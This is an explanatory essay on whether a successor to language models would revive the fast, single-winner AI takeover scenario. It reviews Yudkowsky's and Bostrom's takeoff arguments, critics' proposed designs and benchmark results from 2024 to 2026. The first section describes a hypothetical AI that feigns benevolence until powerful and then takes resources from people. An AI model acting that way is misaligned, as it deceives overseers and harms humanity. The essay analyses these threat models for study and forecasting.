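# Whether a successor to language models would revive the fast, single-winner, alien-goal AI takeover scenario

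## The old takeover scenario and why language models weakened it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems take control of the world's future from people. In the version that dominated discussion in the 2000s and early 2010s, a small team with modest computing power builds a system with goals that give no weight to human welfare, and the system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or months. The best-known writers on this scenario were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought such ideas to a wide audience. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, then developed in a way that fits the scenario badly, and many researchers dropped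 it. A minority expects language models to stall and a different kind of AI to replace them, which raises the question of whether the old scenario would become plausible again.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including learning new work unaided. Superintelligence is AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The takeoff is the transition to superintelligence from AI that has little impact. It counts as fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years.

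### The original scenario

The core idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve its own design would get better at improving it, creating a loop he called an intelligence explosion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and talks in which Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over how such a loop would run. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability". In a 2011 talk at the trading firm Jane Street, he said he and his colleagues pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a programming team much like the small AI projects of the day would add some deep insights of its own to the published science and, working in a basement, build a program able to rewrite itself.

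By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours. After that, the system could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular-scale machines, which it might start building by ordering custom proteins over the internet. He wrote that the argument would still hold if the rise took two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, so the range that people consider a normal pace of change is narrow on the machine's scale. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

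Hanson objected most to the word "local", which means that the increase happens inside one project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. His counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but despite his rare foresight, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he thought minds would prove similar. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, which a few people can have. Much of their disagreement is about how far the problem of AI can be reduced to a few big ideas.

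Bostrom's definition, as Katja Grace (2014) summarised it in *Superintelligence 7*, is that a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. He calls a world unipolar if one project or system reaches that position, and multipolar if several stay in balance. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so the number of winners depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. A rival six months behind is nearly level in a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-week takeoff it has not begun when the leader finishes. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, thought the required jump unlikely because technologies usually spread, and a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete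 everyone else.

The remaining feature is the system's goals, which can be called "alien" because they do not come from human motives and give human welfare no weight. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) describes the danger as indifference to people, rather than the resentment that drives robot rebellions in science fiction. Human survival takes energy and materials, and a superintelligent system with some other use for them would have no reason to leave them to people. It might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop, so good behaviour early on would prove little.

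On this account, programmers would build such a system unintentionally. Yudkowsky and colleagues held that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by introspection, so a list of good-sounding rules would leave most of it out. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the default outcome, researchers with shallow insight build a system that improves itself haphazardly. Its values drift until it is clever enough to guarantee that its next version will share them, and they are then permanently fixed.

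### What language models are, and what they seemed to show

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the network receives a passage of text written mostly by people and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. This is a form of imitation learning, because the system learns to act by reproducing recorded human behaviour.

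Developers then train the model further to make it useful. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Because reinforcement learning does not need human examples to copy, it can in principle produce behaviour no person has shown.

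The resources needed to train a model are usually given as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Scaling means increasing compute, data and parameters while keeping broadly the same method. Algorithmic progress means improving the method so that the same ability takes less compute.

Each feature of the old scenario seemed to lose ground to these systems.

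*Speed.* As developers scaled their models up, the error in predicting text fell along smooth curves that held over many powers of ten. Each advance cost much more than the one before and brought a roughly predictable gain. A discontinuity, meaning a jump in capability far above the earlier trend, came to look unlikely, especially one achieved by a small team working in a basement.

Language models have made a single winner seem less likely. The largest training runs need data centres that only rich organisations can pay for, but there are several such organisations. They use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and have repeatedly matched one another's models within months.

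Language models weakened the case for alien goals because nobody had to write human values down as a list. A network that predicts what people write learns their concepts, including moral ones. Language models also usually interpret instructions with common sense, whereas earlier writers feared that an AI would follow them literally, with disastrous results. Yudkowsky and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2010 that a solution might involve an AI that learned human values by observing people and asking them questions.

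None of this refuted the scenario. Understanding human values does not guarantee acting on them, and the argument from human text covers less of a model's training as the share of reinforcement learning grows. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces how Hanson's side of the argument passed to Christiano, the leading gradualist, who restated it in 2018 and still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The smooth curves, the cluster of rival firms and the human-sounding behaviour are observations about language models, and they apply to another kind of AI only to the extent that it shares the properties that produced them.

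### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Bostrom put the question of speed into a simple relation, which Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives in words and which can be written as

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt its rate of change. O is optimization power, the effort going into making the system smarter. R is recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system smarter. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* stresses that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single number only in a toy model. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. By his definitions, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These ranges are wider than the ones now in common use.

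The relation separates two causes of speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 100,000 person-years of research and that 5,000 people are working on it. They need twenty years. If AI systems come to do as much research as 200,000 people, the same work takes six months, and the takeoff is faster because optimization power has risen. Now suppose instead that AI does none of the research, but someone finds a different method that requires only 500 person-years. The same 5,000 people finish in about five weeks because recalcitrance has fallen.

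The first route, in which AI does AI research, is more familiar, and most forecasts of a fast takeoff from language models depend on it. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared it to reinvesting the returns on a bond. Ability grows linearly if effort stays constant, but exponentially if the system's own ability supplies the effort, because growth is then proportional to existing ability. He argued that such a loop should either stall or accelerate sharply, since a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

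A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that the exponential equation works for any growth rate and doesn't distinguish fast from slow, so everything depends on an estimate nobody had supplied. This is correct about the equation. Bostrom's relation shows what the estimate would have to cover. If optimization power (O) grows in proportion to intelligence (I) while recalcitrance (R) stays constant, growth is exponential, but if R also rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posed this as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a given improvement produces. The answer also affects the number of winners because, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

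The original scenario included the second route, although it drew less attention. *Hard Takeoff* lists self-improvement as one source of a jump in ability, and another is the chance that a few last changes take a mind design from mediocre to excellent. Yudkowsky's example was the chimpanzee, which shares about 95% of human DNA and has a brain with similar gross anatomy, but has no technology. He said the comparison only lightly suggests such a jump, because the human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for much complex adaptation to occur.

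He also pointed to what people now call an overhang, meaning resources already in place that a new method could use at once. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so if the obstacle to AI is a missing idea, very fast hardware will already be available when someone finds it. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise thought AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody solved it. Yudkowsky allowed, however, that a 10,000-fold increase in computing power might speed up a system's improvement only tenfold, which he still considered a lot.

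One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* doubted Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance, because the overhangs of hardware and readable content had probably been used up already and were one-off events in any case. If so, the argument for a fast takeoff has to rest on optimization power alone. The objection has some force against language models, which already run on every available chip and have been trained on most of the internet. It would have less force against a method that needed far less hardware or text, since that method could use the data centres that already exist.

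The basement version requires a much shorter distance to superintelligence than a fast takeoff alone does. Using the invented figures, a team of fifty would need ten years to cover 500 person-years of work, and larger competitors would have time to notice and catch up. For the team to finish in six months, the distance would have to be 25 person-years. A new method could therefore be easy enough to improve for a large industry to reach superintelligence within weeks, but still too hard for a small group to get there alone.

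### The question as a conditional

In this debate, a paradigm shift means that a different learning method replaces language models as the route to the strongest AI. Better language models and language models with extra tools do not count. Whether such a shift will happen and what it would bring are separate uncertainties, best kept apart by asking which features of the old scenario would return if language models stalled short of AGI and something else replaced them.

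The scenario's three features, a fast takeover, a single winner and alien goals, need not return together. Speed depends on how hard the new method is to improve between its first impressive results and superintelligence. The number of winners depends on that speed, on what the method costs to run, and on how quickly rivals can learn of it and copy it. The goals depend on what the system learns from and what its training rewards. A method might be very easy to improve yet spread to a dozen firms before any of them reached superintelligence. Another might take ten years to mature and still produce a system with no human motives.

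## What the critics of language models say is missing, and what they would build instead

The best-known researchers who expect language models to stall disagree about why, and about what to build instead. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran Meta's AI research for twelve years, thinks text contains too little about the physical world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks models carry over too little of what they learn to new situations. François Chollet, a former Google engineer, has a similar complaint but proposes a different remedy. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think a system that learns by imitating people cannot go far beyond them.

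### Too little about the physical world

LeCun made his latest full case in September 2026, in a keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV. In the edited Chinese transcript, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he tells the audience to stop working on language models. Much of his evidence concerns things that children and animals find easy. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours. Car companies have billions of hours of recorded driving, including what the human driver did at each moment, and still have no car that can drive itself anywhere without a person on standby. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks.

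The argument LeCun repeats most often compares the amount of data a large language model trains on with the amount a young child takes in through sight. The model trains on roughly 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at about three bytes each. Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview from the newsletter of an investor in LeCun's company, gives the figures for the child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and each carries about one byte a second.

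Text: 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes per second ≈ 10^14 bytes

Each is about 100 terabytes, and a person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

LeCun's calculation does not establish this. In an earlier version, reported in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), he put the text at 2 × 10^13 bytes and the child's vision at 10^15, fifty times as much, because he assumed that the optic nerve carried 20 megabytes a second. He has since cut his estimate of the nerve's flow to a tenth and raised his estimate of the text fivefold, which makes the totals about equal, but he still draws the same conclusion.

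Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, whereas a sentence in a physics textbook condenses many observations. In a July 2026 talk in Paris, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun accepted that video is redundant, but he thinks it is rich in evidence about how objects move and behave. His argument has more trouble with people blind from birth, who receive almost none of the 100 terabytes and still grow up with ordinary common sense. Whatever a child needs from the world must therefore also be available through touch, hearing and conversation.

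At most, the comparison supports training on video as well as text, which any large AI company can do. LeCun's case for a different kind of system depends on a separate claim that the training method that works for text fails for video.

A language model only has to score a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A black-and-white picture of just 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 versions. Developers can train a network to output a single predicted frame, but when several futures are possible, the frame with the smallest average error is a blurry mixture of them. LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not exactly which way. He told Gamble that he spent about ten years failing to make pixel-by-pixel prediction work. In a conversation with Manyika in the journal *Daedalus*, he recalls hoping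 that video would unlock everything else, but it turned out to be much harder to learn from than text.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out the detail. A network called the encoder, E, turns what the system sees now, x, into a list of numbers. The encoder also turns what the system sees later, y, into such a list. A second network, the predictor P, estimates the later list from the earlier one, given the action a that the system took in between. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error:

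error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

The bars stand for the distance between the two lists. Because the encoder helps set the target, it can lower the error by dropping unpredictable details, such as the direction in which the pen falls. The same freedom can cause a problem called collapse, in which the encoder turns every scene into the same list. The error is then zero, but the encoder has learned nothing. Designers can prevent this in several ways, such as penalising an encoder whose output varies too little from scene to scene.

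LeCun calls the predictor a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. An AI system can use such a model to plan. Given a picture of the finished task, it runs the predictor forward over many candidate sequences of actions and looks for the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again.

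The clearest demonstration so far is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta published in June 2025 (abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). The researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used under 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that takes actions into account. Given a picture of the goal, robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the robot video could pick up and place objects without any reward or practice on the task. This is good evidence that a system can learn to plan mostly by watching, but poor evidence that it can learn as efficiently as a child. A million hours is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do much more than move objects.

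LeCun exempts programming and mathematics from his criticism. He thinks language models work well in these fields because much of the reasoning in them consists of manipulating symbols. AI research is largely programming and mathematics, so language models could help people find a successor to them even if his other criticisms are right. His statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions goes too far. They already write programs, run them and fix the errors, which they could hardly do without some ability to predict the effects of a change.

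LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. According to 雷峰网, at least three other groups of researchers use the term for different designs. Google DeepMind's Genie generates video that responds to the user, on the theory that a model must learn physics to generate a realistic enough next frame. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, builds three-dimensional scenes, and the chip maker Nvidia trains robots in physics simulators. A successor based on world models could therefore easily come from one of the current leading companies.

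### Lessons that do not carry over

Sutskever puts less emphasis on what models learn from and more on how badly they learn. He explained this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in full as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, when people tried many ideas on a small scale. From about 2020 to 2025, he says, companies mostly scaled one recipe because it was a low-risk investment. But pretraining data is finite, and Sutskever does not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects a return to research, this time with very large computers.

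Sutskever thinks the central problem is generalization, the ability to apply what was learned in practice to unfamiliar cases. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He also suspects that companies unintentionally make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. This would explain how a model can pass very hard exams and yet, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

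One objection to this comparison is that evolution gave people a head start that a new network lacks. Patel raised a version of this objection when he suggested that pretraining might do for models what evolution does for humans. Sutskever accepts the point for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that the brain has a better general method of learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people may do mathematics using abilities that evolved for language, tool use or planning.

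Sutskever has ideas about what that method is and declined to describe them, because companies no longer discuss such things openly. He did talk at length about one ingredient, the value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the usual reinforcement learning for language models, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and that one score then has to serve as the verdict on every step. A value function can give a verdict along the way. The classic way to learn one is temporal difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988:

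V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of a situation s, r is the reward just received and s′ is the situation that follows. The factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing sees the estimate drop at once and can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Sutskever suggests that emotions do something similar for people. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and stayed articulate and good at puzzles, but needed hours to decide which socks to wear. He does not think value functions are the whole answer, because reinforcement learning can do the same things without them, but more slowly.

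The system he hopes to build would be like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would start out knowing little and learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. This requires continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills after release. On this view, a superintelligence is a very fast learner that would go through a period of trial and error after its release.

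His remarks on computing power bear on the basement scenario. AlexNet, the image recognition network that started the current boom in 2012, used two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the design on which nearly all language models are built, used at most 64 processors from 2017, which he reckons equal about two of today's. So a small group could discover and demonstrate a new method, although he expects the best system to need much more computing power. One possible obstacle he mentions is that neurons may do more computation than people assume. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that his company had raised $7 billion and might soon show its first product, which the headline calls a language model.

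Chollet had expressed much the same complaint as a formula six years earlier. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his measure for a given task is roughly

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalization) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization is difficult when a task differs greatly from what the system has met before. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level of skill, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well it generalizes. Sutskever's second student scores far higher than the first on this measure. LeCun proposes a similar test in his 2026 keynote. He would judge a system by how quickly it learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly.

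Chollet built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models did very badly on ARC for years but have since become good at it.

Chollet's preferred remedy is program synthesis, the search for a short computer program that reproduces the examples. If a ten-line program correctly transforms three grids, it will probably transform a fourth, so a few examples are enough. The search is difficult because 50 basic operations can form 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 3^10, or about 59,000, programs would remain, which a laptop could check in moments. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded Ndea, announced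 in January 2025, to develop this combination of search and learned guidance.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the approach depends on the network that guides the search. A network that has learned which operations suit familiar puzzles may guide the search badly when the puzzle is really new, which is when Chollet most needs it. Some abilities, such as recognising a face, can't be written as a short program. Language models are good at proposing programs, and entrants to the ARC competition have used them to do so. Developers may therefore end up adding program synthesis to language models.

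### The limits of imitation

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that a system that learns from human records cannot find out what no human has recorded. People who rate a model's answers impose a similar limit, since they cannot reward a good idea that they fail to recognise. The essay builds on Sutton's 2019 argument, which he called the bitter lesson. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, researchers keep building their own intuitions into AI, and these systems keep losing to methods that learn for themselves with a great deal of computing power.

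Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs written by mathematicians, then generated and learned from a hundred million more by trial and error, using software that checks whether each step is valid. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this kind of learning to the rest of life. An agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's models mostly handle short conversations and carry little over from one to the next. It would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as words. Its rewards would come from measured results. A health assistant's rewards might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and a language tutor's on the pupil's exam marks. A separate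 network would choose which measurements to reward based on what the user asked for, and would adjust that choice over time based on how satisfied the user was. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of independent learning.

The agent would also plan with its own world model and might develop ways of thinking that do not use human language. The essay supports this by arguing that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might explain it by God. People got past those explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

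AlphaProof is a favourable case for them, however, because a proof checker gives fast and perfect feedback, while most feedback in life is slow and ambiguous. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered board games and video games but did not move from simulations to open-ended problems. They expect agents to do so now because of two advances that came from language models: recent agents can operate a computer, and recent training methods can improve open-ended reasoning.

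This puts the essay somewhere between a replacement for language models and a plan for developing them. It allows an agent to use a language model's reasoning when planning, and it describes a transition that may already be under way. Sutton has since taken a harder line, telling Patel later in 2025 that language models are a dead end. In his lecture slides, to know something is to predict experience, and intelligence serves to maximise reward. This view leaves little room for imitation. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

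### The designs compared

The critics disagree about what language models lack. If Sutskever is right that the learning method is the problem, a network trained on a million hours of video will still generalize badly. Even a better learning method will achieve little with text alone if LeCun is right. LeCun and the Silver–Sutton camp also disagree about reward, which Sutton considers central to intelligence but the V-JEPA 2 robots did not use.

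Of the designs compared here, brain-like AGI comes closest to the old takeover scenario. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term for a future AI that learns by the main methods of the human brain. In his account, most of the brain starts out nearly blank and learns to predict and plan, while a smaller, inborn part supplies rewards such as relief from hunger or the approval of others. He classes this system as a kind of reinforcement learning. Byrnes studies the design because he thinks it is likely and dangerous, and he is not trying to bring it about.

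Four properties determine how much of the old scenario each design could bring back. The more a system depends on human data, the more human its concepts and habits are likely to be. The compute it needs limits who can build it and how many copies can run in existing data centres. If developers can combine it with a language model, it starts with most of what people have written down. A system also has to act on goals of some kind to take over anything on its own.

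| Design | Dependence on human data | Likely compute | Can join a language model? | Acts on goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's JEPA world model | Little need for text; learns from video, much of it filmed by people | Moderate; summaries are cheaper to predict than pixels, but video is bulky | Yes; researchers have joined V-JEPA 2 to one | Yes, once someone sets an objective for the planner |
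| Sutskever's on-the-job learner | Much less than language models; later learning comes from the work itself | Small to demonstrate, large for the best systems | Unknown | Probably, though perhaps without pursuing a single reward |
| Chollet's guided program synthesis | Few examples per task; the guiding network needs more | Small or enormous, depending on how well the network narrows the search | Yes; a language model can propose programs | Only the problem it is given |
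| Silver and Sutton's experiential agent | Some at the start, then a shrinking share | Probably high, because long attempts teach little each | Yes in the 2025 essay; Sutton now sees little point | Yes, over months or years |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Not essential; could read as people do | Low; he guesses about one gaming graphics card | Could use one as a tool | Yes |

The entries for compute are the least certain because nobody has built any of these systems at full capability. In Patel's interview, Sutskever says that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because each attempt is long and teaches the model relatively little. This supports the high estimate for learning from experience, at least with current methods, though he expects a better method would change that. Byrnes's figure is based on estimates of how much computation the brain does, which Sutskever warns people may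 have underestimated.

The column on language models is better supported, because there are working examples. A version of V-JEPA 2 connected to a language model set records among models of its size at answering questions about video, and LeCun expects language to serve as an interface to whatever system does the thinking. Joining the two would have mixed effects on the old takeover scenario. A fast learner that started with a language model's knowledge could have much less to learn, which would shorten the takeoff. It would also acquire human concepts along with that knowledge, and the companies that own the best language models would be well placed to build it. A system designed to learn without human data would have more to learn and would be stranger.

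Four of the five designs would pursue goals, but in different senses. The V-JEPA 2 robots stop when the scene matches the goal picture. A successful agent of the kind Silver and Sutton propose would keep choosing actions for their effect on its reward years ahead, including actions that look useless or harmful in the short run. Sutskever has doubts about that kind of agent. He describes people as only partly driven by reward, since they tire of one aim and move on to another, and suggests that it may be better not to build a reward-seeker "in the usual sense".

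### How fast the critics expect progress to be

Some of the leading advocates of a new paradigm do not expect a sudden takeoff. People who discuss AI takeover often attribute this view to the leading advocates in general, and they tend to confuse forecasts of when the new kind of system will arrive with forecasts of how quickly it will improve afterwards.

Of these critics, LeCun most clearly expects gradual progress. He said at Brown University in April 2026 that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. He added that the problem is almost certainly harder than people think, as it has been for seventy years. In the near term, he expects world models to control factories, engines and other industrial equipment. His forecast is about when human-level intelligence might arrive, but nothing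 in it suggests a sudden leap at the end. Chollet has argued since 2017 that an intelligence explosion is implausible.

Silver and Sutton are harder to classify. They call the transition imminent and expect agents that design and run their own experiments to produce new materials, drugs and technologies "at an unprecedented pace". But they also suggest that the time needed to gain experience, such as by testing a new drug in the real world, may act as a natural brake on AI's improvement of itself. Running many agents at once weakens the brake a little, since 10,000 agents collect 27 years of experience in a day, but a six-month trial would still take six months. The brake would be weakest on AI research, the activity that matters most for a takeoff, because that research needs few such trials and its experiments finish as fast as computers can run them.

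Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, is 5 to 20 years away. Patel argued that copies of such a learner could take every job in the economy at once and pool what they learned, which people cannot do, and that the result would amount to a superintelligence even if the system never redesigned itself. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but said its speed was hard to predict, because the world is large and parts of it move slowly. He expects diminishing returns from copies of one researcher, since research benefits from people who think differently.

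Sutskever also expects several such systems to appear at roughly the same time. When one company succeeds, he says, its rivals will not know how, but they will know that something different is possible and will start looking for it. Patel objected that the first company could put a copy into every occupation before the others had begun. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition against it. The leading companies' record of catching up with one another supports him, but they all used much the same method.

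So the common remark holds for LeCun and Chollet, holds partly for Silver and Sutton, and is misleading about Sutskever, who expects several winners but describes a system that could improve very quickly. Byrnes rejects gradualism outright and expects a fast takeoff from brain-like AGI. He disagrees with Sutskever less than it seems, since both think the brain uses a learning principle that today's models lack and that a small group with modest hardware could find it. Sutskever expects years of specialised learning and commercial competition to follow the discovery, while Byrnes expects that getting from there to superintelligence would take very little further work.

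## Whether scaling has stalled: the record from 2024 to 2026

The case for a successor is strongest if language models stop improving before they reach AGI. In late 2024 and 2025, many researchers thought progress had begun to stall, because larger training runs were improving models less than developers had hoped. Most test results since then suggest that models have kept improving, though several weaknesses critics named remain.

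### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, Sutskever told the machine learning conference NeurIPS that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because the supply of text is finite. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the evidence the following May in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest known pretraining runs, did not seem much better than models that had used far less compute. Most reports blamed a shortage of good text, but low returns from adding more text of reasonable quality would also explain the public evidence.

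However, these two models were a poor test of pretraining. Redwood thought that OpenAI had probably not given GPT-4.5 much effective reinforcement learning, because a model of that size is inconvenient to train further. Grok 3 came from xAI, whose methods were probably somewhat behind those of its rivals.

Chollet pointed out that models had grown enormously but had barely improved on the first version of ARC, his test with coloured grids, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. GPT-4.5 reached about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%.

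When a 2025 survey asked how likely "scaling up" current AI approaches was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). People quote this figure more often than any other as evidence of expert doubt. The survey appeared in a panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, published by the field's main scientific society (AAAI, 2025). It sampled 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 53% were from North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

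The question asked about scaling up all current approaches, not only language models. A researcher who expected language models to reach AGI with two or three new ideas could still have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence that experts doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, but weak evidence that they expected something else to replace language models.

In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 added to the doubts by scoring 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's test. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that slow or absent progress on problems that people find easy was enough to rule out AGI in the very near term. After GPT-5 came out in August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) substantially lowered its probability of AGI before 2029.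 Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

### Test scores since then

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle as the first version, but a puzzle may combine several rules, and a person needs about five minutes to solve one instead of half a minute. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%, with the best models from Google and Anthropic within about two points of it.

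ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People could solve every game. All the models tested at launch scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

Six months later GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the test setup, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down, and Astra scored 62.7%. On the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9% at lower cost. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi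 Mowshowitz, and 100% on the adapted one.

The higher score is legitimate by Chollet's own rule, which rejects software built for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize also counts a player's moves to measure how much experience it needs to learn a game. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines.

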